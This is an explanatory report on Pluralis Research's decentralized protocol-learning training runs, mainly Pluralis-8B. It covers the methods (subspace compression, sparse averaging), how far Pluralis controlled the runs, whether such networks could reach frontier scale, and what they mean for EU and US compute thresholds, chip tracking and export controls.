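# Pluralis Research's decentralized training: what it means for compute governance and open-weight frontier AI

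## What is protocol learning, and what has Pluralis trained with it?

Protocol learning is a method of training AI models on computers that belong to many owners. The computers are connected only over the ordinary internet, and each holds only part of the model. Pluralis Research, a small AI laboratory, named the method and has completed three training runs with it since September 2025. The method matters for policy because most plans for overseeing powerful AI assume that a developer trains such models in a few large data centers, where a government can find the hardware and someone responsible for it.

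### Why compute governance leans on concentrated hardware

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and computing power it needs. Its basic measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Governments can track where advanced chips are, use export controls to keep them from certain countries or buyers, and require developers to report training runs that exceed a compute threshold, the level above which legal duties apply.

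Compute governance is easier when the hardware sits in few places. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call large data centers an attractive lever because they are easy to detect and belong to a handful of entities. The biggest training runs at the time drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. A chip registry is manageable if most of the chips are in known buildings. A reporting duty requires a developer who knows the total compute used and can be held accountable for reporting it. Export controls work best against a buyer who needs thousands of top-end chips at once and cannot substitute scattered cards already in private hands. The Decentralization Research Center found in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026) that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, while working alternatives exist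 everywhere else. Control over hardware during training also matters more when the developer later releases an open-weight model, one whose full weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download.

Some kinds of training outside a single data center weaken these levers more than others. Kryś and colleagues reserve the term "distributed training" for runs that one company coordinates across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. Such a run still has an owner who can file a report or receive an order. Decentralized training uses computers that many independent parties contribute over the internet. Kryś and colleagues' definition also rules out a central coordinator, although they acknowledge that no training protocol had fully removed one. Pluralis's runs use contributed hardware but have so far also relied on a coordinator.

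Alexander Long, a computer scientist with a doctorate and over three years as an AI engineer at Amazon, started Pluralis in December 2023. The company had raised $7.6 million by March 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*). *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) argues that volunteers will never supply enough computing power for a leading model, so contributors must be able to earn from what they train. The central condition of protocol learning is therefore that no participant should ever obtain the full weights, because anyone who did could run a copy elsewhere and pay the others nothing.

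### Splitting a model across the internet

Most decentralized projects before Pluralis relied on data parallelism, in which each node or group of nodes holds a copy of the model, trains it on different data and periodically synchronizes with the others. Kryś and colleagues report that newer algorithms have cut synchronization traffic by up to 500 times. The copies of INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. But data parallelism requires every participant to have room for a whole copy, which limits the size of the model, and it gives every participant the weights.

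Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers into consecutive stages and gives them to different nodes, so each machine needs memory only for its own stage. The difficulty is the traffic between stages. For every piece of text, activations (the intermediate results) travel forward and gradients (the signals that tell each layer how to change its weights) travel back. This traffic is also harder to compress. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) explain that activations lack the redundancy of the weight gradients that data-parallel copies exchange, and that approximation errors build up from layer to layer. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues still listed large savings in pipeline parallelism as an open question.

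*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, in which each microbatch, the unit of text that moves through the pipeline, was one sequence of 4,096 tokens (word fragments). The model represents each token by 5,120 numbers of 32 bits, so passing a microbatch from one stage to the next means sending about 671 megabits. Without compression, this would take about 3.4 seconds at 200 Mbit/s, the minimum download speed that Pluralis accepted. A graphics processor (GPU) in one of the middle stages typically needed less than 0.3 seconds to process a microbatch, so it would have been idle more than nine-tenths of the time. With 100-fold compression, the transfer takes about 0.03 seconds and fits within the computing time.

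Subspace networks achieve that compression by constraining the model itself. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer passes its output through a final matrix, which Ramasinghe and colleagues call a projection matrix, and adds the result to a running sum. Subspace networks keep the rows of all these matrices in one shared subspace of *k* dimensions, where *k* is much smaller than the full width *d*, so everything the layers add also lies in that subspace. Let *U* be a *d* × *k* matrix whose columns form an orthonormal basis for the subspace. The sender subtracts the position and token embeddings, *P* and *T*, from the activations *X* and transmits (*X* − *P* − *T*)*U*, which is *k* numbers per token instead of *d*. The receiver multiplies by the transpose of *U* and adds back *P* and *T*, which both machines can look up. This recovers *X* exactly because *X* −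 *P* − *T* already lies in the subspace. The gradients sent back are compressed in the same way. In Pluralis-8B, *d* was 5,120 and *k* was about 51.

The constraint makes the model less flexible. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while the unconstrained version would have about 12 billion. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that this does little harm because projection matrices move toward low-dimensional subspaces during ordinary training anyway. In their experiments, billion-parameter models trained over 80 Mbit/s links learned as well as models trained over 100 Gbit/s data-center connections.

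Several machines hold each stage and train it on different text, so their copies have to be kept in agreement. Pluralis Research's *Memory & Communication* puts a middle stage of Pluralis-8B at about 907 million parameters. Sending all of them once would take nearly two and a half minutes at 200 Mbit/s, while a training step lasted about 50 seconds. The machines therefore train their copies independently and average 5% of the weights every 20 steps, choosing a different 5% each time, so that all the weights are covered after 400 steps. Each slice takes about seven seconds to send. The exchange runs in the background, and each machine applies the average as a correction to its current weights rather than overwriting what it has learned in the meantime.

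### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis first combined these ideas publicly in September 2025 with Node0-7.5B, which processed 36.6 billion tokens. On its *Protocol Learning Workshop* (2026) page, Pluralis calls Node0 the world's first public model-parallel training run over the internet. Node0 used subspace networks, but copies of the model had to exchange compressed gradients and wait for one another at every step. Pluralis introduced sparse background averaging later, with Pluralis-8B and Node0's successor system, Agora.

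That run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. The network trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web pages, using 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* gives 531.8 billion tokens for the same run, about 6% more. The lower figure agrees with the 60,000 steps that Avraham and colleagues report, at roughly 8.4 million tokens a step.

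In total, 176 operators contributed 330 nodes, but Pluralis capped the number at 60 at a time. Turnover was heavy, with 669 joins and 607 departures. A joining node usually had out-of-date weights and had to catch up for 500 steps, around seven hours, before its work counted. When a large group of contributors left at once near step 40,000, the training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) rose but recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

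Pluralis says its runs use instances from major cloud providers and small operators on GPU marketplaces, as well as home machines. It restricted entry to consumer and workstation cards plus one data-center card, the L40S, and 55% of the nodes used one of two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or 5090. But the median contributor machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory and a 703 Mbit/s connection, which looks much more like a rented server than a home gaming computer.

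Avraham and colleagues measure efficiency as tokens per second divided by the combined rated speed of the pooled chips. The run sustained about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens per teraFLOP (a trillion operations) of rated capacity. Pluralis Research's public dashboard gives 6.74 for a comparable model on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-center chip, at a single site. The network was therefore 63% as efficient, which is the headline figure, and needed about 1.6 times as much rated capacity for the same output. This is a modest loss of efficiency for chips of mixed types on internet connections, whose owners were free to unplug them.

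The evidence on learning quality is thinner. Pluralis-8B finished with a training loss of 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compare it with a centralized reference run on identical data, whose loss was slightly lower, but that run stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, so there is no reference loss to compare with the final one. The reference run used the same compression and sparse averaging, which makes it a good test of how unreliable contributors affected training, as Avraham and colleagues intended. But it can't show how compression affected learning at this size. The available evidence on that comes from Ramasinghe and colleagues' experiments and from a one-billion-parameter test in *Agora*, which ran for about 10,000 steps and found no visible difference from a centralized run.

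### How much stayed in Pluralis's hands

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". A single admission service controlled who could join, checked that each machine ran unmodified software, and assigned it to a stage. It also issued short-lived credentials, so Pluralis could expel a participant by declining to renew them. The first and last of the seven stages ran only on Pluralis's machines, and each of the five middle stages had four Pluralis nodes throughout. Contributors sent in their weights for averaging, but only Pluralis nodes computed the averages. Pluralis also saved the checkpoints (stored copies of the training state) from which newcomers started. In May, the dashboard showed that Pluralis also ran all the trainers, the processes that fed text into the pipeline and relayed data between stages.

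One reason to give the averaging to reliable nodes is that if a machine drops out partway through computing an average, its slice of the weights goes unaveraged for everyone. Another is security, since Pluralis Research's *Overview* of Agora lists defense against participants who deliberately sabotage training as future work.

Pluralis does not publish its share of the computing power over the whole run, but the stage-by-stage figures in *Agora*, measured between steps 20,000 and 30,000, allow an estimate. The table lists these figures with the parameter counts from Pluralis's documentation.

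| Stage | Pluralis nodes | Contributor nodes | Trainable parameters | Pooled capacity (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 0 | 1.37 billion | 4,030 |
| Five middle stages together | 20 | about 60 | 4.5 billion | 27,658 |
| Last | 16 | 0 | 2.73 billion | 8,061 |
| Total | 44 | about 60 | 8.6 billion | 39,749 |

Pluralis supplied about 504 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) per node in the first and last stages. If its 20 nodes in the middle stages matched that, the company supplied about 22,200 TFLOP/s in total, or 56% of the pool. If those 20 nodes instead used L40S cards, rated at 362 TFLOP/s, the share would be 49%. Either share is close to half and far below the 92% that the dashboard showed in mid-May, when the run was just opening to outsiders.

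Pluralis's share of the capacity probably understates its role, though. No contributor trained the first and last stages, which hold about 47% of the trainable parameters. Since the arithmetic per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, Pluralis did nearly half of the work in those two stages alone. If the nodes in the middle stages divided their work in proportion to capacity, Pluralis's total share was about two-thirds.

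Pluralis had machines in every stage, which together held the whole model. This is hard to reconcile with Avraham and colleagues' statement that no single party ever possesses the full weights, although no contributor did. Pluralis-8B also could not have kept training without cloud machines, because they ran its first and last stages and the pipeline cannot work without those stages. Yet the company says that training should continue at reduced speed if a jurisdiction revoked its cloud contracts at short notice.

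The next run, Pluralis-13B, made communication between machines more direct but centralized their coordination. It took place in September 2026 and processed 62.4 billion tokens, about an eighth as many as Pluralis-8B. Pluralis describes it as a systems test. Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture* sets out the new design, in which machines pass activations directly to one another instead of through separate trainers. During Pluralis-8B, the nodes found each other and tracked progress through a directory spread across the participating machines, which became noticeably slower once contributors joined. Pluralis has replaced that directory with a central Metadata Store on its own infrastructure, where every machine must register and look up its peers. In late November 2026, the company's list of previous runs ended with Pluralis-13B, and its home page also mentioned a current run without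 naming it.

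## Could a decentralized network reach frontier scale?

Pluralis-8B used about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used some 16,000 times as much, or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends in AI. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes that decentralized training would probably work at that scale, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

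### Would the method work at that size?

Slow connections hurt a pipeline less as the model gets wider, an effect researchers call the square-cube law. Traffic between stages grows in proportion to the width, *d*, while most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by matrices whose size grows with *d*². Doubling the width therefore doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, which halves the ratio of communication time to computing time. Adding layers does not have this effect, and faster chips partly undo it because they shorten computing time without reducing traffic.

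In Pluralis-8B, bandwidth was no longer the main constraint on contributors. Avraham and colleagues found that nodes with faster connections did no more work than nodes near the 200 Mbit/s minimum. Latency, the delay before data arrives, mattered more. The most distant nodes processed about 40% fewer batches than the closest ones. Some of that difference came from hardware, because the distant nodes mostly used consumer graphics cards.

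The square-cube law does not help with keeping copies of a model in sync, because the number of weights to exchange also grows with *d*². Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years if every copy exchanged full updates at every step over a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s.

Developers can reduce this traffic in several ways. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each copy trains alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges. Copies can also send each number in fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and keep the rest for a later exchange. These savings multiply, because DiLoCo reduces how often the copies communicate and the other methods reduce how much they send. Copies can also communicate in the background, as they did in Pluralis-8B.

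Epoch AI gives the example of scaling up INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained by exchanging 8-bit updates every 100 steps. Using 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the entries would cut traffic eightfold, so the same connections could train a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so compute would rise 64-fold. Overlapping communication with computation would let the model double in size once more, raising compute another fourfold. Together, these changes would take INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, far above any decentralized run to date but still short of the frontier.

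The best test of this reasoning so far is Covenant-72B, a model that the company Covenant AI trained through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for computing work. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant held a full copy of the model on at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips and, after every 30 steps, sent updates compressed more than 146-fold. An exchange took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, the figure was about 82%.

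Covenant-72B also learned reasonably well. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much data. The result is reassuring, but the comparison is imprecise because the two models used different data and training methods, and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

Epoch AI estimates the loss in quality more directly. In the DiLoCo experiments it cites, going from one model copy to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 copies (about 8 to the power of 4.4) would need roughly 1.5 to the power of 4.4, or six times, as much compute for the same result. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and 10,000 copies is more than a thousand times eight. Pluralis faced the same trade-off on a small scale. The last stage of Pluralis-8B held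 back the whole pipeline, but Pluralis did not add machines there because more copies would have raised the risk of their weights drifting apart.

Pipelines have had a much shorter test at large model sizes. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter model that the company Macrocosmos split into 16 stages and trained on 48 separately located A100 chips, with three copies of each stage. The system trained about 65% as fast as the same chips would have in one place. Macrocosmos chose all the hardware, which was in five American data centers, and stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run shows that a pipeline over the internet can train a model of this size at a useful speed, but it was far too short to show how well such a model would learn.

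The table compares the main runs. Except for Pluralis-8B, the compute figures use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Splitting method | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Data parallelism | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B | Data parallelism | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
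| Covenant-72B | Data parallelism | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | Pipeline and data parallelism | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B | Pipeline and data parallelism | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about a hypothetical company that links 23 of its own sites. The sites have 10 gigawatts of power in total and are connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fiber that carries 6 petabits per second. This is distributed training in the sense used here, so it doesn't depend on thousands of independent owners taking part. According to the study, ordinary internet connections would quickly become a bottleneck for such a run.

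Epoch AI's optimism about the method is plausible on the evidence so far, but nobody has tested the method beyond a few dozen copies of a model or about a hundred machines. Coordination may be a harder problem than bandwidth. Lookups in Pluralis-8B's shared directory took nine to ten times as long once contributors joined.

### Could anyone gather the hardware?

Pluralis-8B's training averaged about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 40 days, using roughly 104 nodes. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 350 years. Finishing it in 100 days would require about 135,000 such nodes, and a run the size of Grok 4's would require five times as many to finish in the same time.

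Scaling losses would add to this, by an amount that depends on how the nodes are arranged. With seven stages, as in Pluralis-8B, 135,000 nodes would mean about 19,000 copies of each stage, and under the naive rule above, the compute needed would rise almost sevenfold. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would normally train a much larger model. A trillion-parameter model, cut into pieces the size of Pluralis-8B's middle stages, would have about 1,100 stages. With only about 120 copies of each, the compute needed would rise about 2.5-fold. This gives Pluralis's approach an advantage over schemes in which every participant holds a full copy of the model, provided that a pipeline can work at that depth, which is far beyond Orion-100B's 16 stages.

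Enough chips certainly exist. Going by rated speed, 135,000 of these nodes equal about 52,000 H100s. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025 at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, with about 300,000 in the largest data center. Epoch AI separately estimated that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. But much of the rest is already in use, and its owners would want to be paid. Cruz quotes $1.25 an hour to rent an A100, which is slightly slower on paper than the average Pluralis-8B node. At that price, 135,000 nodes would cost about $400 million for 100 days.

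In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) argues that payment can solve this problem, citing Bitcoin, whose network pays "miners" in new coins for repeating a particular calculation. Mining drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts, about one-seventieth as much. Mining involves no floating-point operations, so Long compares power use rather than computing speed. Long concludes that the right incentives can assemble far more computing capacity than any single company controls, and already have.

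Epoch AI estimates that the Bitcoin network's mining equipment is worth roughly $30 billion, based on about $30 million per exahash per second of mining capacity and some 943 exahashes per second in operation. That sum would buy about one gigawatt-scale AI site, which could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This would still be a frontier run, but by this measure Bitcoin no longer has a lead over the largest companies.

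The two measures differ because mining capacity costs much less per watt than AI capacity. Epoch AI's cost estimate assumes mining machines that would draw about 14 gigawatts across the whole network, close to Long's figure, which works out to about $2 billion to build each gigawatt. The budget in the 10-gigawatt study comes to about $24 billion per gigawatt, most of it for servers. Miners spend relatively little on equipment and a lot on electricity, whereas the main expense for AI is chips.

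Capital is the better measure of whether a network could grow to frontier scale by attracting new equipment. Mining machines cannot train a model, so contributors would have to buy AI chips, bidding against the companies that already buy most of them. Long's comparison is also out of date, because those companies are now building gigawatt-scale sites and 17 gigawatts is no longer 70 times what one of them can assemble. Long's argument is stronger for chips that people already own, because a network that used them in idle hours would have to compensate owners for little more than electricity and inconvenience. Long also notes that a decentralized network can include data centers as well as the scattered home machines that a conventional training cluster cannot use.

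Recruiting contributors is also easier for Bitcoin. Miners work almost independently and receive a coin they can sell immediately, whereas contributors to a protocol model would receive a share in something that has no value until training succeeds. Long raised this objection in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) and replied that a network could begin with smaller, specialized models useful in their own right, and grow from there. No network has yet made this work at anything near the necessary size.

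Volunteers alone would probably not be enough. Membership in Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, surged early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Epoch AI puts the project's peak speed at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Sustained for 100 days, that would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comparable to the training compute of GPT-4-generation models. But this overstates what the project could have contributed to training a language model. The peak was brief, and Long reports that about 1.4 million of the roughly two million devices were CPUs, which are poorly suited to such training, rather than GPUs.

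Recent runs offer some direct but mixed evidence of demand to participate. Requests to join Pluralis-8B came from 612 internet addresses, and Pluralis never admitted two-thirds of them, mainly because the run was full. Those 612 addresses were many more than the run could use, but they equal less than 0.5% of the 135,000 nodes in the example. Covenant-72B rewarded its participants and allowed up to 20 to contribute to each update. An average of 16.9 did, and Covenant AI had to extend the training schedule because participation was lower than planned.

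### How the forecast looks after a year

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in decentralized runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year. Decentralized training was then still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier training. If both trends continued, it would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031.

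Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training can keep growing 20-fold a year for the five and a half years it would need to catch up with a frontier that kept growing fivefold a year. From Folding@home and Bitcoin, it infers that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, which with longer runs would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much training compute. It says this would sustain the current growth for three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three. Catching up would require runs more than ten million times larger than those of 2025. This is far beyond Epoch AI's highest estimate, so the case for its conclusion is stronger than it suggests.

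Growth in 2026 has fallen well below the trend. A 20-fold increase on the largest runs of 2025 would mean a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B, announced in March, appears to be the largest completed so far, at about 5 × 10²³. That is less than twice the compute of Consilience 40B, and Epoch AI already knew that Covenant-72B was in training when it made its forecast. There are so few of these runs that a single large one could still restore the trend. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a trillion-parameter run on the part of Bittensor that had trained Covenant-72B. A high parameter count alone would not restore the trend, since a larger model can be trained with less compute. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 1/700 of the compute.

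The network behind Covenant-72B was probably also further from the frontier than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI put it at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. But the settings that Lidin and colleagues report imply that 20 participants processed about 236 million tokens every 21 minutes. For a model of this size, that is about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, nearly 4,000 times less than a frontier data center. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, similarly contrasts the run's roughly 160 chips with the tens to hundreds of thousands used to train frontier models.

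Frontier models may require less compute than these comparisons assume. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these include models that advanced the frontier of capabilities. A forum user notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure covers later stages of training as well as the initial one. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that because the disclosure covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest could have used more, and he guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them.

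A target of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, whereas Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. A decentralized network would probably need more compute than Anthropic did to reach the same ability, because it would lack the company's unpublished methods and suffer the scaling losses described above. The 10²⁶ FLOP alone is five times what Folding@home could have supplied in 100 days at its peak, but only one-thirtieth of what Epoch AI thinks Bitcoin's capital could buy. Reaching that level therefore depends mostly on paying contributors well enough, which neither Pluralis nor any other project has yet shown it can do at scale.

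## What would it change for chip tracking, reporting thresholds and export controls?

The legal compute thresholds discussed here range from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and decentralized runs have so far passed only the lowest. Chip tracking and export controls apply to hardware rather than models, so decentralized training raises different difficulties for them.

### Reporting thresholds

Providers' obligations under the EU's AI Act depend on two compute thresholds. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Its provider must then document it. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also notify the Commission, assess the dangers and report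 serious incidents. Providers can contest the presumption.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that uses the same 10²⁶ figure. Both states took the number from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

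| Threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Pluralis-8B | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 3.2 times as much | one-fifth as much |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 325 times | 20 times |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 3,250 times | 200 times |

Pluralis-8B is below all of these levels, although the same network would have crossed the first one if it had run for about 130 days instead of 40. Covenant-72B and Consilience 40B are above it. European law would also be the first to apply its stricter duties to a decentralized run. The scaled-up version of INTELLECT-1 that Epoch AI described would use about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough for the EU to presume systemic risk but far below the thresholds in the American laws.

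Spreading a training run across many owners' machines does not reduce the compute that counts toward these thresholds, because they apply to the model, not to each machine. Anyone who knows the model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on can estimate the total, and Pluralis published its own figure. It is harder to find someone who is required to report it.

### Who is the developer?

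Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator but can be the consortium as a whole, depending on the contracts and circumstances, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines are not binding, but they will guide enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

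Pluralis would be the obvious provider of a model trained like Pluralis-8B, because the company decided who could join, assigned the work and kept the checkpoints. Its contributors look more like suppliers. Similarly, under the guidelines, a website that hosts someone else's model does not become its provider by storing the files.

If a future network had no coordinator, only the consortium as a whole would be left to answer for the model. Pluralis-8B had 176 operators, whose machines joined and left throughout the run. A group like that has no obvious contact for a regulator, and someone who lent a graphics card for a weekend probably shouldn't be held responsible for the model. The terms under which contributors earn their shares might count as a contractual arrangement, but they wouldn't necessarily authorize anyone to act for the rest. A regulator would probably look instead for whoever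 offers the finished model to European customers, since under the guidelines it also matters who places a model on the market.

In California, the revenue test creates a larger gap than the compute threshold. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Glassman explains in *California's SB 53*. Affiliates' revenue counts too, but the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines affiliates by control, and independent contributors do not control one another. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $400 million. A network with hardly any revenue could pay for that run in shares of the future model, and its coordinator would avoid most of the duties that a large company would face for an identical model. Legislators can close this gap while keeping the compute threshold, for example by counting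 a run's cost as well as the developer's revenue.

A protocol model would also lose an advantage that European law gives to open models. The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but only if they publish the parameters, including the weights, under a free and open license. A protocol model cannot meet this condition, even if all the network's software is open and anybody can join, because its design is supposed to prevent anyone from extracting the full weights. Covenant-72B's participants each held a full copy of the model, so a model trained that way can qualify if its developer publishes it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it matters most between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, where the largest decentralized runs now are.

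### Are compute thresholds still useful?

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued against compute thresholds in his autumn 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies unless legislators keep raising it. But developers also learn to get more from the same compute, so a higher threshold misses models as capable as those the law was written for. He cites 8-billion-parameter models that matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. Some models also improve by reasoning for longer when they answer a question, which further weakens the link between training compute and ability. Ball thinks decentralized training also gives developers a way to hide how much compute they have used.

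This last argument is strongest against proposals, discussed by Ball, that would make data centers verify the identity of customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. A developer who divides a run among several providers might stay below the limit at each of them. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and consider it much more feasible now that copies of a model can train for long periods without synchronizing. They think providers could detect it from traffic patterns, but only by sharing information with one another. Dividing a run doesn't put a model below a threshold that counts all of its training compute, but enforcing that threshold still depends on someone being able to add up the compute used at each provider.

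The usual reply to Ball is that a threshold only has to work as a first filter. Kryś and colleagues describe compute as a rough proxy for capability that can direct attention to the riskiest models. European law uses compute in much this way. Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP triggers a presumption that the provider can rebut, and the Commission can also designate a model below that level. Ball partly agrees, calling thresholds a reasonable approximation for what the four largest companies would train over the following couple of years.

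Those years have nearly passed, and Ball's argument about efficiency still holds. As developers get more from the same compute, a filter set at 10²⁶ FLOP can miss capable models even when a company trains them in its own data centers. Decentralized training makes the problem worse only if networks can match companies' results with similar compute, which none has done. For now, the efficiency gains are a reason to pair the threshold with tests of what models can do, whoever trains them.

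### Can governments still track the chips?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two compute governance researchers, told Transformer, an AI policy publication, that fears of governments losing track of who can train frontier models are overstated. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that only around a dozen companies own data centers with enough compute for frontier models, even when several sites are combined. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and could share that information to catch anyone who splits a training run across several providers. Secret data centers are also unlikely, because the buildings would be large and need huge amounts of fiber-optic cable between them.

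This is a good argument about distributed training, which is mostly what the article means by "decentralized", because the same few companies own the chips whether they put them in one building or ten. Parts of the argument fail for a network of independent owners. Pluralis-8B needed no new cables, only 200 Mbit/s connections. More than half of its nodes used consumer gaming cards, so a list of large buyers would not include their owners.

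Tracking a dozen companies' purchases also could not rule out a network of frontier size. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need the equivalent of about 52,000 H100s by the earlier estimate, or 0.3% of the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025. A register covering 99% of that stock could still miss enough chips for the run.

Other parts of the argument hold up better. The typical contributor machine in Pluralis-8B looked like a rented server, and rental companies have customer accounts and payment records. Pipeline training is also fairly easy to spot on a network. Each middle-stage machine handled about 2.6 microbatches a second and sent about 13 megabits of compressed activations and gradients for each one. That is roughly 35 Mbit/s of outgoing traffic around the clock, which is unusual for a household but not for a server. Model copies that train independently and synchronize every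 half hour are harder to recognize.

A decentralized network's own publicity is probably the best source of information for governments. A network that needs more than 100,000 machines from strangers has to advertise, explain how to join and tell people what they will earn. Governments would know that such a run existed long before they could list its participants. A closed group could avoid this publicity by recruiting privately, but it would find it much harder to assemble the hardware.

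Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is easier to spread across sites than initial training on text because the chips exchange updates less often. As developers devote more compute to it, large sites and fast cables may become less reliable signs of frontier training. Kryś and colleagues also expect decentralized networks to suit this later training well.

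The main American proposal for tracking individual chips is the Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of the annual defense bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that it would be in a package of amendments to the Senate version. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate a security mechanism on covered chips exported or transferred abroad, to detect illegal diversion (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

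Possible chip-tracking mechanisms include inspections, statements from companies and signals that reveal a chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, one of the group's members, privately told him it could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

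The bill is meant to catch smuggled chips. Even if the mechanism works perfectly, it would help keep those chips out of a decentralized training network but would not reveal that the network existed or how much compute it had used. A card that stays with its lawful owner in Germany would pass every location check while training a model for a network coordinated from elsewhere. The requirement does not cover cards that never leave the United States.

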